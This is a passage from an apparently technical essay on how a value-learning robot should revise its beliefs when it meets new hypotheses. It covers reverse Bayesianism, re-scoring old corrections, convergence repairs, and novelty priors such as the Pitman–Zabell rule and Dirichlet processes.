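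Her objections favoured H2 over H1 only because H2 predicted more of them. If noise explains the objections, they are no longer evidence that she cares about the floor. Statisticians call this "explaining away". For example, a wet lawn is evidence of rain, but much weaker evidence once we learn that the sprinkler was on. Under H3, the odds should therefore return to their starting value of 2 to 1 that she does not care about the floor.

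The table compares this assumption with two others the robot could make. In every row, H3 has 52% and the catch-all keeps 13%. The robot has no opinion about the floor if the catch-all is true.

| What the robot assumes about the floor if H3 is true | She cares about the floor | She does not | She cares about the floor, once she confirms that noise is the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old ratio still holds (133 to 1 that she cares) | 86% | 0.6% | 99.3% |
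| The original odds return (2 to 1 that she does not) | 52% | 35% | 33% |
| She cares only about speed and noise | 35% | 52% | 0% |

As the last column shows, a robot that carried over the old ratio would still be 99.3% sure that she cared about the floor after she had told it that she was objecting to noise. It would keep choosing slow plans to protect the floor because of six objections that had nothing to do with the floor.

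The second row assumes that people who mind noise are as likely as others to care about their floors, and that noise makes her object equally often whether or not she cares about the floor. If wear on the floor caused additional objections, her record would still be slight evidence that she cares about it.

A defender of reverse Bayesianism could accept the second row by reading the old hypotheses strictly. H1 is then that she cares only about speed, and H2 is that she cares only about speed and the floor. H3 excludes both, so the robot's awareness has expanded, and H2 can stay 133 times as probable as H1. "She cares about the floor" is a broader claim, true under H2 and under part of H3. Karni and Vierø's theorem preserves the ratios between old states but does not cover claims that are also true in some of the new ones.

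On a looser reading, H1 is only that she does not care about the floor, and H2 is that she does. Either could be true of someone who minds noise, so considering noise splits both into more specific hypotheses. The rule would require the ratio between the probabilities of H1 and H2 to stay at 133 to 1, which is wrong if noise explains the objections.

The robot cannot tell which reading it originally had in mind, because it had no concept of noise to distinguish them by. Steele and Stefánsson consider a similar defence, in which the claim that light always has the same measured speed became a different proposition once physicists knew about relativity. They think this is ad hoc, because it is more natural to treat the claim as the same throughout. Programmers could stipulate the strict reading for a value learner, but the rule would then preserve a ratio of little practical use, because how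 far the robot should go to spare the floor depends on the broader claim.

### Rules that allow more change

Steele and Stefánsson examine a weaker principle, Awareness Rigidity, under which the agent keeps its old probabilities only on the assumption that things are as it previously thought possible. For an expansion, this means assuming that none of the new possibilities is true. The second row of the table satisfies this principle on the strict reading. The robot's odds between H1 and H2 stay at 133 to 1 if it assumes that H3 is false, but its overall odds that she cares about the floor fall to about 1.5 to 1.

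Some refinements are counterexamples to Awareness Rigidity. When every old possibility splits, as in the cinema example, the assumption excludes nothing, so the principle is as strict as reverse Bayesianism. Mahtani's coin is another counterexample. Suppose the onlooker now gives heads 50%, a lion 40% and Stonehenge 10%. If he assumes the coin will not land Stonehenge up, his probability for a lion is 44%, but Awareness Rigidity requires it to stay at 50%. Steele and Stefánsson leave open whether an expansion could reasonably violate the principle.

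Steele and Stefánsson conclude that no general rule determines which beliefs a person should hold fixed when her awareness grows. Philosophers sometimes defend Bayes' rule by showing that anyone who plans to update differently can be led into bets that together guarantee a loss. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that such an argument could support a general rule for new ideas, because people cannot always plan their response to an idea they have not had. Designers of a value learner, however, have to write some procedure for handling new hypotheses before they know what those hypotheses will be.

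For these designers, the most useful part of Steele and Stefánsson's account is that the ratio of two possibilities' probabilities stays the same if Awareness Rigidity holds for both and the new possibilities favour neither. Steele and Stefánsson acknowledge that this follows from its conditions by logic alone, but designers can still use it as a check. Learning that someone minds noise favours neither coffee nor tea, so a robot's odds between those two should stay the same. Its odds on whether she cares about the floor fail the check, because they depend on objections of hers that noise may explain.

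Elmitt (2023), in *Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson. Beyond Uncertainty*, separates two reasons for their conclusion. The first is that reverse Bayesianism gives counterintuitive results when a new idea is relevant to old ones. The second comes from their formal model, in which awareness growth changes the set of possibilities associated with every proposition and so may affect any belief. Someone who preferred a different model could reject the second reason but would still have to answer the first.

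Karni and colleagues relax the rule differently, by letting a discovery rule out old possibilities. They describe an injured athlete who believes that a painkiller gives him an even chance of competing next month, and that without it he will not be ready until next year. He then discovers that the drug is so addictive that he would need rehabilitation after taking it, so he could not compete next month and might never compete again. The discovery adds a new consequence and eliminates an old possibility. The revised rule preserves the probability ratios only among the old possibilities that remain.

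The cleaning robot might similarly learn that the floor is bare stone, which echoes loudly and cannot wear down. This would introduce noise as a possible concern and rule out H2. H1 would rise from 0.3% to 0.4%, and H3 and the catch-all would share the other 99.6%. Karni and colleagues add that the timing can affect decisions. If the athlete must choose after learning that he might never compete again, but before realising that he will certainly miss next month, he may still take the drug.

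This revision does not help when noise only weakens the case for H2, because the remaining possibilities must keep the same probability ratios. Karni and colleagues justify this restriction by arguing that evidence can falsify a hypothesis but can only support its truth. Explaining away neither falsifies nor supports H2, since it leaves H2 possible but removes the reason for believing it.

Piermont (2021), in *Unforeseen Evidence*, allows ratios to change without ruling out a whole hypothesis. In his example, a patient thinks he has disease A with a probability of 1/2, or B or C with a probability of 1/4 each. His doctor then tells him that C has two variants and that his tests rule out the second. Piermont's rule, extended Bayesianism, works in two steps:

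1. The patient divides C's probability between its variants without changing the total for C. He might give each variant 1/8.
2. He applies Bayes' rule to what the doctor told him. With the second variant gone, A has 4/7, B has 2/7 and C has 1/7.

A remains twice as probable as B, but C falls relative to both. In general, two possibilities keep the same probability ratio if the evidence rules out no part of either. If it rules out part of one and none of the other, the second can only gain relative to the first. Reverse Bayesianism is the special case in which nothing is ruled out.

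The rule imposes almost no constraint when a discovery adds a new dimension, such as noise. On the loose reading, some people mind noise and some do not, both among those who care about the floor and among those who do not. Learning that the person minds noise therefore rules out part of H1 and part of H2, but the rule does not specify how much of each. The robot may adopt any new odds between them, as long as it gives no probability to anything it had considered impossible. Piermont thinks this flexibility is appropriate and compares such discoveries to paradigm shifts.

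Extended Bayesianism thus allows the robot to return to odds of 2 to 1 that she does not care about the floor, but only after it learns that she minds noise. Until then, nothing has been ruled out, so the robot must keep its old odds of 133 to 1 that she does care. Even then, it can make this change only if its first step treated minding noise as about 267 times as probable for someone who does not care about the floor as for someone who does. The robot knows nothing about people that would suggest so strong a connection. It needs the connection only to cancel what it concluded from the ten evenings before it had thought of noise. If it kept a record of those evenings, it could instead return to its original odds and score the same objections again with H3 included.

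## Re-scoring past corrections under a new hypothesis

The cleaning robot can check how well H3 (the person minds noise) would have predicted what happened on the ten evenings, instead of carrying over its old odds. Objections that fitted neither H1 (she cares only about speed) nor H2 (she cares about speed and floor wear) could then support H3, even though she made them all before the robot had thought of noise. Some philosophers have thought that Bayes' rule does not allow this.

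### Old evidence and new theories

The philosopher Clark Glymour described the difficulty in 1980. For half a century before Einstein's general theory of relativity, astronomers had known that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. Einstein's theory explained the shift, and physicists counted this in its favour. But a scientist who is already certain of the evidence E gives it a probability of 1, whether or not she assumes the theory T. Bayes' rule then gives

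P(T | E) = P(T) × P(E | T) / P(E) = P(T) × 1 / 1 = P(T)

so the evidence cannot make the theory any more probable.

Daniel Garber replies that scientists do learn something new in such cases, namely that the theory implies the old evidence. The philosopher Howson argues that this approach cannot solve the problem and that classical Bayesian theory already has a straightforward solution. Jefferys, in *Bayesians Can Learn from Old Data*, attributes Glymour's conclusion to an elementary error. *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (2025) points out that Glymour considered one theory in isolation, whereas scientists were choosing between two. They should compare the probability of Mercury's motion under Einstein's theory with its probability under Newton's. The same comparison works for the robot, because the probability of six objections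 in ten evenings under H3 does not depend on when the robot thought of H3.

This reply assumes that the learner can already assign the new theory a probability. Earman and others stress that a standard Bayesian cannot, because a hypothesis outside the original space has probability zero, and no evidence can raise it. Wenmackers and Romeijn therefore address the problem of new theories first. Their example of a food inspector who tests five dishes, all positive, shows how much a new theory can change. If she started with even odds, she should at first consider a dirty kitchen more than three million times as probable as a clean one.

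She then suspects that her test strips are contaminated, which would make five positive results certain. A dirty kitchen gives those results a probability of only 0.00032. If all three hypotheses have equal priors, she can conclude without ordering another dish that contaminated strips are 3,125 times as probable as a dirty kitchen. Even if contaminated strips have a prior of one in a thousand, and the other two hypotheses split the rest equally, contaminated strips are still about six times as probable as a dirty kitchen.

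### Shaving off from the prior

Earman described a new theory as "shaven off" from the catch-all. Wenmackers and Romeijn turn this into a procedure. The learner returns to the beliefs it held before seeing any evidence, gives the new hypothesis part of the catch-all's prior, and reapplies Bayes' rule to the whole record.

Suppose H3 takes 0.08 of the catch-all's 0.10 and predicts objections on 60% of evenings, while the remaining catch-all still predicts them on 50%.

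| | Prior | Probability of her exact sequence of answers | Probability after re-scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1: speed only | 0.60 | 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.2% |
| H2: speed and floor wear | 0.30 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 31% |
| H3: noise | 0.08 | 1.2 × 10⁻³ | 57% |
| Remaining catch-all | 0.02 | 9.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 12% |

Moving four fifths of the catch-all's current probability to H3 without re-scoring gave H3 52%. With re-scoring, H3 gets 57% because it predicts her record better than the catch-all did. The ratio of H2 to H1 is still 133 to 1.

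Re-scoring also restores the robot's original odds about the floor, conditional on H3, without any special rule. The robot only has to divide H3's prior between people who care about the floor and people who don't, and predict the same rate of objections from both.

The designers should be cautious, because they chose H3's prior and predicted rate after seeing her answers. Wenmackers and Romeijn accept that nobody can unlearn evidence, but suggest setting a prior retroactively from base rates or other objective information. For the robot, this could be the share of other households in which someone minded noise. The predicted rate is more suspicious, because 60% is exactly the rate in her record and so favours H3 more than any other rate would. If H3 instead gave equal weight to every rate from 0% to 100%, its final probability would be 32%, behind H2's 49%.

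### What the robot has to store

A robot that kept only its posterior could not re-score her answers under H3. The posterior summarises them only for the hypotheses the robot had at the time, which ignored noise. Six objections to loud plans would have left H1 and H2 with the same probabilities as six objections to quiet plans, although only the objections to loud plans support H3.

The robot therefore has to store the corrections themselves, with enough detail about each plan to work out features it does not yet have. The speed and floor wear of each plan would not be enough. It would also need something from which it could later calculate loudness, such as a sound recording or the planned route and motor power. (Recording sound in a family home has an obvious cost in privacy, which the designers would have to weigh against this benefit.)

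Old evidence can support a new hypothesis much more strongly if the hypothesis predicts which plans she will object to. Suppose H3 predicts objections to 80% of plans that include the hallway outside the child's room and 20% of other plans. If she objected on all five hallway evenings and on one of the other five, H3 gives her exact answers a probability of 2.7%, compared with 0.12% when it predicted a 60% chance of objection to every plan. Its posterior rises from 57% to 97%.

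The robot should also store what happened separately from its interpretation. The inspector first described her evidence as five infected dishes. Once she doubted the strips, she had to redescribe it as five dishes that appeared infected. Wenmackers and Romeijn conclude that "raw data should be sacrosanct". A robot that had logged the six objections as user errors and deleted the details would have nothing left to re-score. Bobu and colleagues' robot arm could go back to the original push after learning a new feature only because it had kept a record of that push.

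### Hypotheses that fit the past too well

Suppose a language model compares the robot's log with a television guide and finds that one of four particular programmes was on during each of the six evenings when she objected, and that none of them was on during the other evenings. The hypothesis that she objects exactly on evenings when one of the four is on gives her record a probability of 1. Even with a prior of only one in a thousand, taken from the remaining catch-all, its posterior would be 86%, and H3's would fall to 8%. The next few evenings would probably refute it, but by then the language model could have found another coincidence.

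Sterkenburg and de Heide show that a learner can be misled in this way forever. They start from a guarantee that standard Bayesian learners have. If a learner's hypotheses include the truth, its predictions converge on the true probabilities with probability 1. It is enough that the learner holds a "grain of the truth", meaning that for some fixed number a above zero,

P(E) ≥ a × H*(E)

for every possible record E. Here H* is the true hypothesis and P(E) is the probability the learner gives to the record. A standard learner that gives H* a prior of a meets this condition automatically, because a × H*(E) is one of the terms it adds up to get P(E).

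A learner that accepts new hypotheses keeps the guarantee if they eventually stop arriving, since from then on it is a standard learner. If they never stop, it can lose the guarantee. This happens most easily in the silent form, where the learner can give a new hypothesis any posterior. Suppose a person objects on 90% of evenings, and the learner already has the hypothesis that she does. New hypotheses keep arriving under which she is certain to accept tomorrow's plan, and the learner gives each one a posterior of 15% when it arrives. It will then repeatedly put the chance of acceptance at 15% or more when the true chance is 10%.

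The paper's main counterexample shows that shaving off does not prevent this, even though a new hypothesis can take only as much probability as the catch-all has. In a simple version, a learner assigns a prior of 0.9 to the truth, that a coin is fair, and 0.1 to the catch-all.

1. The first newcomer takes half of the catch-all's prior, the second takes a quarter, and so on, so the catch-all never runs out.
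2. Each newcomer comes with a list of every flip so far, which gives the past a probability of 1. It predicts heads on the next flip with a probability of 90%, and treats the coin as fair after that.
3. Between arrivals, the probability that the older hypotheses give to the whole record roughly halves with every flip.

Six flips are enough to overcome the first newcomer's low prior of 0.05. The fair-coin hypothesis gives those flips a probability of only 1/64, so the newcomer ends up with 78% of the probability, and the learner expects heads with a probability of 81%. The second newcomer has half the prior, but one more flip before it arrives makes up for that. Each later newcomer's smaller prior can similarly be offset by a longer run of flips before it arrives, so the learner's predictions never settle at 50%.

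This can happen even though the truth keeps its prior of 0.9 throughout, because the guarantee depends on the predictions the learner actually made, and a newcomer's perfect record consists of predictions that nobody made at the time. Suppose the coin lands tails each time a newcomer has just predicted heads. The learner gave tails a probability of less than a quarter, while the truth gave it a half. With every arrival, the product of the learner's actual predictions therefore falls by at least half relative to the truth's, and it eventually drops below any fixed fraction of it.

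Sterkenburg and de Heide think the greater danger is that new theories keep gaining too much probability, whereas Earman worried that later theories would start with too little to compete.

Their result assumes that the learner must accept every new hypothesis, even when its existing ones predict well. They acknowledge that people normally look for a new hypothesis only when the old ones fit badly. A robot that did the same would query its language model less often, but this would not fully solve the problem. Even when the robot already has a true hypothesis, chance will sometimes produce a record that fits it badly enough to cross any fixed threshold, and the robot would start searching again.

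### The forward-looking repair

Sterkenburg and de Heide repair the procedure by changing how the learner scores a newcomer on old data. They ignore the probability that the newcomer itself gives to the record. In its place they use the product of the learner's own predictions at the time:

H_new(E₁, …, E_t) := P(E₁) × P(E₂ | E₁) × … × P(E_t | E₁, …, E_{t−1})

The idea comes from research on combining forecasters, some of whom join late. A late forecaster counts as having agreed with the group until she joined. Similarly, a new hypothesis enters with a posterior equal to its prior, and only its later predictions can change the posterior.

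The television hypothesis would gain nothing from its perfect fit under this rule. The rule also limits the combined weight that all new hypotheses can take when they are added. With an initial catch-all of 0.1, the older hypotheses always keep at least 90% of the weight they would otherwise have had, so the true hypothesis keeps some weight once somebody has stated it. Sterkenburg and de Heide prove that the learner's predictions of the next observation then converge on the true probabilities with probability 1, whatever rule generates the new hypotheses from the data. They conjecture, but have not proved, that the same holds for predictions about the entire future. The theorem covers only predictions, so a robot could come to predict a person's objections perfectly without knowing why she objects.

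If the cleaning robot follows the paper, it leaves the catch-all out of its running predictions and compares only the stated hypotheses. The drawback is that her six objections then no longer support H3. Her record is about 20 times as probable under H3 as it was under the robot's predictions at the time, but this repair discards that factor. H3 therefore enters at 8%, whereas full re-scoring would put it at 64%.

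The difference changes what the robot does tonight. If the plan is worth 10 under H1, 4 under H2 and −5 under H3, its expected worth is −1.8 with full re-scoring, so the robot should leave the floor alone. With the repair it is 3.3, so the robot should run the plan. If she kept objecting on 60% of evenings, it would typically take about 13 more evenings for H3 to overtake H2.

Sterkenburg and de Heide consider their rule a natural way to express that a hypothesis is first tested after someone has formulated it. The rule also answers Earman's complaint about counting evidence twice, first to think of a hypothesis and then to confirm it. But the food inspector would have to order a sixth dish before becoming more confident that her strips were contaminated, although the first five results already point clearly to contamination. The cleaning robot would likewise need another noisy evening. And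 some people will not supply more corrections, perhaps because they have given up objecting to a machine that ignored them.

Convergence therefore conflicts with responsiveness to old corrections. A guarantee about the distant future is worth less to a household than a quiet evening this week, and false hypotheses that the robot never considers are hardly a problem for the family. But a robot that revises its account of someone's values after every coincidence would also serve her badly, so designers have reason to look for a rule between these extremes.

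### Rules in between

*The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* argues that old evidence can confirm a new theory, but that fitting the theory to that evidence can lead people to overestimate how probable the theory makes the evidence. The robot could therefore hold some corrections back, showing the language model only the first five evenings and scoring the H3 it proposes on the last five. The table compares this rule with the others, assuming three objections in each half. All the figures leave out the catch-all.

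| How the robot treats the old corrections | H3 after the first ten evenings | H3 after ten more evenings with six objections |
|---|---|---|
| Scores H3 on all ten | 64% | 93% |
| Scores H3 on all ten, but caps it at 25% on arrival | 25% | 70% |
| Scores H3 on the five evenings held back | 21% | 64% |
| Gives H3 no credit for any of them | 8% | 38% |

Holding corrections back wastes some of the evidence, and it protects less well as the language model proposes more hypotheses. A hypothesis that made random predictions would have a 1 in 32 chance of matching all five held-back evenings, so if the model proposed hundreds, several would pass by luck. The robot could avoid wasting evidence by having the model list possible values before seeing any corrections, much as Wojtowicz and colleagues had a model list reasons before learning from anyone's choices. All ten evenings would then be a fair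 test of the values on the list, but the list would omit any value that only her corrections could have suggested.

The 25% cap comes from an earlier version of the repair in the same paper. In that version, the learner may give a newcomer any posterior, including one based on old evidence, within a cap on each newcomer and a total budget for all of them. Sterkenburg and de Heide prove that this version also converges, but they regard it as mainly a technical device because the budget has no natural meaning. A large budget also slows learning. With a cap of 25% and a budget of 5, twenty newcomers could each take the maximum, which would shrink the older hypotheses' probabilities by a factor of about 300. If one of the older hypotheses were true, later evidence would have to make up for that loss.

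A complexity penalty lets the robot use every correction but makes it harder for contrived hypotheses to benefit. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) explains the standard measure, Kolmogorov complexity, which is the shortest-program length that Armstrong and Mindermann used, in bits. In the usual version of the penalty, each extra bit halves a hypothesis's prior. A hypothesis that simply lists ten unpatterned answers needs about ten extra bits, which divides its prior by 1,024. This cancels its advantage over a hypothesis that predicts objections half the time, which gives the record a probability of 1/1,024. Dividing the television hypothesis's prior by 1,024 would lower its posterior from 86% to about 0.6%. The coin example would also stop working, because each flip observed before a new hypothesis is proposed would add another bit to that hypothesis's list.

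Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly, so a real robot would need a substitute, such as the length of a hypothesis in words or code. The choice of language then matters a great deal, because, as *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* notes, someone can design a language in which an arbitrarily complex string has a short description. "She minds noise near her sleeping child" is short in English but very long as a rule about microphone readings. Background knowledge helps, since a robot that already has concepts of children and sleep needs fewer additional bits to describe the idea. A length penalty still works against people with unusual reasons. If someone minds only one particular whine from the motor, and only on school nights, her reason takes longer to describe than a general dislike of noise, so the robot would need more evidence before accepting it.

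If the robot can ask her, it has less need to rely on old corrections. Her answer is new evidence, which counts in full under all of these rules. Suppose the probability that she would confirm noise was the problem is 95% if H3 is true and 5% otherwise. One such confirmation would raise H3 from the 8% that the forward-looking repair allows to 63%, almost as high as re-scoring all ten evenings would.

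## Priors that give novelty a probability

The cleaning robot's designers gave the catch-all a prior of 10% for no particular reason, and that choice limited the probability H3 could receive once the robot thought of noise. The robot might get a better figure from experience. It should expect more new concerns if the person keeps raising ones it has never heard before, and few if she has repeated the same two complaints for a year. To turn this into a number, the robot has to assign a probability to a concern it cannot describe.

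### Betting on something new

Suppose the person now gives a reason each time she objects. At the start, the robot cannot assign a probability to "she will complain about noise", because it has no concept of noise. But it can assign one to "her third reason will be the same as her first", because this claim only concerns when reasons occur and whether they match.

Zabell (1992), in *Predicting the Unpredictable*, builds a theory of induction on claims of this sort, using work by the mathematician J. F. C. Kingman. Zabell's example is a naturalist in unfamiliar country who may be astonished to meet a giant panda. She could not have assigned pandas a probability beforehand, but she could have had an opinion about how varied the wildlife would be and how common the most common species would be.

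Three objections can be grouped by reason in five ways. All three reasons may match, all three may differ, or any one of the three pairs may match while the remaining reason differs. The theory's central assumption, partition exchangeability, is that groupings with the same group sizes are equally probable. The robot must therefore assign the same probability to only the first two reasons matching as to only the last two matching. The assumption does not determine the probability that all three match.

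*Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (Schipper, 2022) connects these probabilities to choices. People can bet that the next objection will come with a new reason, even if they don't know what the reason will be. Their choices among such bets reveal how probable they consider novelty.

### Three rules for novelty

The oldest rule extends one by the French mathematician Laplace for cases where all the possible kinds are known. If there are t kinds and kind j has occurred nⱼ times in N observations, Laplace's rule gives kind j a probability of (nⱼ + 1)/(N + t) of occurring next. In 1838, the English mathematician Augustus De Morgan added a category for kinds not yet seen, with probability 1/(N + t + 1). After 20 objections, a robot that knew of two possible reasons in advance would give a probability of 1/23, or 4.3%, to the next objection having a new reason, while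 a robot that knew of none would give it 1/21, or 4.8%.

De Morgan did not justify his rule, but Zabell shows that it is less arbitrary than it looks. Kingman started with a standard prior for someone who knows nothing about a fixed number of kinds, and let that number grow without limit while adjusting the prior to match. The probability of any particular kind shrinks to zero, but the probabilities of the most common kind, the second most common and so on settle into a stable pattern. With no kinds known in advance, this pattern leads to a rule that gives novelty a probability of θ/(T + θ) after T observations, where θ is a positive number and no longer stands for a person's values. De Morgan's rule is the case in which θ is 1, but Kingman's argument does not require that value. The geneticist Warren Ewens arrived at the same model in 1972 while studying mutations.

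Ewens's rule ignores how many kinds have turned up so far. Jim Pitman and Zabell later developed a rule with a second number, α, that takes this into account. After T observations of k kinds,

P(a new kind) = (αk + θ) / (T + θ)

P(known kind j) = (nⱼ − α) / (T + θ)

where α is at least 0 and less than 1, and θ is greater than −α. If α is 0, the rule reduces to Ewens's. Otherwise, it takes α from the count of each known kind and adds it to novelty's share. This matters most for kinds that have occurred only once. With α = 0.5, a reason that the person has given once counts for half as much as it would under Ewens's rule.

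The table gives the probability that her next reason will be new after 20 objections, with θ = 1.

| Distinct reasons so far | α = 0 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8% | 7.1% |
| 5 | 4.8% | 16.7% |
| 20 | 4.8% | 52.4% |

The last row shows the problem with using Ewens's rule for this purpose. A person who has given a different reason every time will probably give another new one, but the rule puts the chance of that at less than one in twenty.

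Schipper describes the rules using an imaginary urn, which starts with one black ball of weight θ. When a coloured ball is drawn, it goes back with another of the same colour. When the black ball is drawn, it goes back α heavier, along with a ball of a new colour that weighs 1 − α. Discoveries can therefore make further discoveries more likely. If the person's next objection brought a sixth reason, the probability of another new one would rise from 16.7% to 18.2% with α = 0.5. If she repeated an old reason, it would fall to 15.9%. A discovery raises the probability of novelty if α is greater than that probability was before. This condition determines whether a learner's sense of its own ignorance should grow or shrink after a discovery, which Karni and Vierø's theory leaves open.

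The robot can use these figures when it chooses a plan. If the person objects on 60% of evenings, the chance that tonight will bring a new reason is 10% with α = 0.5 and 2.9% with α = 0. This chance could serve as the probability of a surprise in Halpern and colleagues' formula for the value of an action. Over the next 20 objections, the probability of at least one new reason rises to 50% with α = 0 and 92% with α = 0.5, so a robot that will work in the same home for years should expect to meet values it has not yet thought of.

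All these figures depend on how finely the robot sorts reasons. "Too loud" and "you'll wake her" might count as one reason or two. With α = 0.5, the probability of a new reason would be 11.9% if the robot sorted the same 20 objections into three reasons instead of five, and 26.2% if it sorted them into nine. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap saw that induction without a fixed list of kinds could start from a relation of "belongs to the same species as", but he put the idea aside as too complicated for the time. The robot would need such a relation for reasons before it could count them.

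### Choosing α and θ

Experience can help set both θ and α. With θ = 1, the expected number of distinct reasons in 20 objections is 3.6 if α is 0 and 8.3 if α is 0.5, and the person's five reasons fall between these. If the designers kept α at 0, they could raise θ to about 1.8, which would make the expected number five and give novelty a probability of 8.3%. Longer records would distinguish the two values of α better, since the expected number of reasons in 200 objections with θ = 1 is 5.9 if α is 0 and 30 if α is 0.5.

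Besides the number of reasons, the record contains how many have occurred once, how many twice, and so on. Zabell credits Alan Turing with noticing, during his wartime codebreaking, that such counts matter. Zabell illustrates this with a die known to favour one face, although nobody knows which, with the other five equally likely. Suppose face 1 comes up 20 times in 100 throws. If every other face comes up 16 times, face 1 is probably the favoured one, and a reasonable estimate of its chance is 20%. If face 2 comes up 40 times, face 2 is probably the favoured one, and the best estimate for face 1 is the average for the five faces other than face 2, which is 12%.

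The Pitman–Zabell rule does not use this information if α is fixed in advance, but a robot that is unsure of α can use it. Suppose the robot keeps θ at 1 and starts with even odds between α = 0 and α = 0.5. For each value of α, it multiplies the probabilities the rule assigned to her successive reasons, and then applies Bayes' rule.

| How often she gave each of her five reasons | Probability that α = 0.5 | Probability that her next reason is new |
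|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 6% | 5.5% |
| 16, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 76% | 13.9% |

Both records contain 20 objections and five reasons. In one, four of the reasons appear only once, which suggests that she has many minor concerns, most of which the robot has not heard. In the other, all five reasons recur, which suggests that the list is nearly complete.

If there are no records, the designers could work out α and θ from their own willingness to bet. Schipper proves that someone's beliefs follow the Pitman–Zabell rule if and only if, besides the usual axioms of expected utility, her preferences among bets meet four conditions:

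- She is indifferent between bets on groupings that have the same sizes.
- She rules out no grouping in advance.
- The value she places on a bet that a known kind will recur depends only on how often it has occurred and on the number of observations.
- The value she places on a bet on novelty depends only on the number of kinds and the number of observations.

If a designer's bets on novelty depend only on the number of observations, her beliefs follow Ewens's rule instead, and a single choice is enough to find θ. Suppose that one objection has occurred, and she can take either a sure payment or a bet that pays $100 if the next reason is new. If she values the bet at $50, and each extra dollar is worth the same to her, then θ is 50/(100 − 50), or 1. If she values the bet at $80, θ is 4.

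Finding both numbers takes two choices. Suppose there have been three objections, and the second and third gave the same reason while the first gave a different one. Let z be the sure payment she considers as good as a bet that the fourth reason will be new, and f the sure payment she considers as good as a bet that it will match the first, both as fractions of the prize. Then

α = (1 − 3f − z) / (1 − 2f − z)

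θ = (6f + 3z − 2) / (1 − 2f − z)

If she values the bet on novelty at $50 and the bet on the first reason at $12.50, α is 0.5 and θ is 1. Schipper's formulas use utilities instead of money, so they also apply to people who dislike risk. This procedure measures what the designers already believe, which may be wrong, so records of real objections are a better guide once the company has them.

### New reasons and old ratios

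Under the Pitman–Zabell rule, the ratio between the probabilities of two known kinds depends only on their counts and α. If the person has complained about the floor ten times and about a blocked hallway four times, the floor is 9.5/3.5, or about 2.7, times as likely to be her next reason when α is 0.5. An unexpected complaint about noise does not change this ratio. Schipper proves in the 2025 version of his paper that the rules of De Morgan, Ewens, and Pitman and Zabell all satisfy reverse Bayesianism, which requires that a discovery not change the ratios between the probabilities of known kinds.

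He also shows that partition exchangeability does not guarantee this result. For example, suppose a robot that learns α from experience again starts with even odds between α = 0 and α = 0.5, and the person gives one reason once and then another reason twice. The robot considers the repeated reason 2.27 times as likely as the other to come next. If her fourth objection gives a new reason, the ratio rises to 2.43. The new reason is evidence for the higher α, which lowers the probability of a reason given once by a larger proportion than that of a reason given twice. The robot's beliefs are still exchangeable and the change seems sensible, so reverse Bayesianism looks too strict here.

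Schipper contrasts these rules with one that the philosopher Theo Kuipers proposed in 1973, which breaks both partition exchangeability and reverse Bayesianism. Under his rule, each discovery widens the gap between common and rare kinds. Schipper suggests that Kuipers may not have had repeated sampling under similar conditions in mind. He also accepts that someone may want to abandon the old ratios if a discovery changes how she interprets earlier events, but says that ordinary sampling does not involve such discoveries. In value learning, the robot makes such a discovery if it learns that noise explains the person's earlier objections. It should then change its mind about whether she cares about the floor, but no rule for counting reasons will make it do so.

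### A person who reacts to the learner

Partition exchangeability also implies that the order of the reasons doesn't matter. Schipper justifies this by supposing that the sampling procedure stays the same from one draw to the next. That is a fair approximation for a naturalist recording bird species, since her notes don't affect which species she sees next, but it is less suited to value learning because the person responds to what the robot does.

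Suppose she gave the same reason for her first 16 objections and a new reason for each of the next four. With α = 0.5 and θ = 1, the probability that her next objection has another new reason is 16.7%, the same as if the four new reasons had come first. But the robot may have fixed the problem she complained about 16 times, and she may have moved on to smaller concerns that had not seemed worth mentioning before. If the robot counted only the objections since that change, it would have four objections with four different reasons, and the probability of a new reason would be 60%.

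Her reactions can also make the probability of novelty too low. A person whose explanations have no effect may stop giving them and just repeat "I don't like it". The robot would count each repetition as the same reason and become more confident that it had heard all her concerns, when she had only given up explaining them.

The robot's choice of plans also affects the record. If it proposes the same plan every evening, it will mostly hear the same reasons, and their lack of variety is weak evidence about plans it has not tried. Designers could restart the count whenever the robot's behaviour changes substantially, but a value learner changes its behaviour whenever it learns something, so few of its counts would grow large.

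### An unlimited number of goals

The novelty rules give the probability of a new kind but don't describe it. A Dirichlet process does both. It uses Ewens's rule for the probability that the next observation belongs to a new group, and draws any new group's properties from a fixed "base distribution". Statisticians call priors of this type nonparametric because the number of groups has no upper limit and can grow with the data.

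The usual illustration is the Chinese restaurant process. Customers enter a restaurant one at a time. Customer i sits at an empty table with probability θ/(i − 1 + θ), and at each occupied table with probability c/(i − 1 + θ), where c is the number of people already there. Everyone at a table shares one dish, drawn at random from the base distribution when the first customer sits down. In inverse reinforcement learning, the customers are pieces of observed behaviour and the dishes are goals or reward functions. *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL* (2020) explains that the Dirichlet process is useful when behaviour may come from an unknown number of reward functions. If designers knew the number, they could use an ordinary clustering method.

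Michini and How (2012), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the process to divide a single demonstration into stages. Most earlier methods look for one reward function that explains everything a person did, and that function may have to be very complicated. Michini and How instead assume that the demonstrator takes each action in pursuit of a simple subgoal, such as reaching a particular place. She chooses the action by the noisily rational formula, with a reward at the subgoal and none elsewhere. The algorithm repeatedly reassigns actions to subgoals and revises the subgoals until both fit the demonstration.

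They tested it on simulated demonstrators in a grid of 400 squares with walls:

- **Three subgoals.** The algorithm found all three locations, although after 100 rounds it had not settled which subgoal some ambiguous actions were aimed at.
- **One reward function.** The demonstrator's reward was a weighted sum of six distances, which suited three older methods better than the new one. The new algorithm predicted actions about as well as they did.
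- **A loop through four subgoals.** The demonstrator ended where it had started. The older methods never settled on a good explanation, while the new algorithm found all four subgoals.

The new algorithm took longer to start than the older methods (about 15 seconds versus half a second) but was at least five times faster per round. However, the simulated demonstrators always made the best choice, and Michini and How describe their tests as far from exhaustive. Their proof that the algorithm converges on the right answer also assumes that the demonstrations come from their model, so it does not apply to someone whose goal the model cannot represent.

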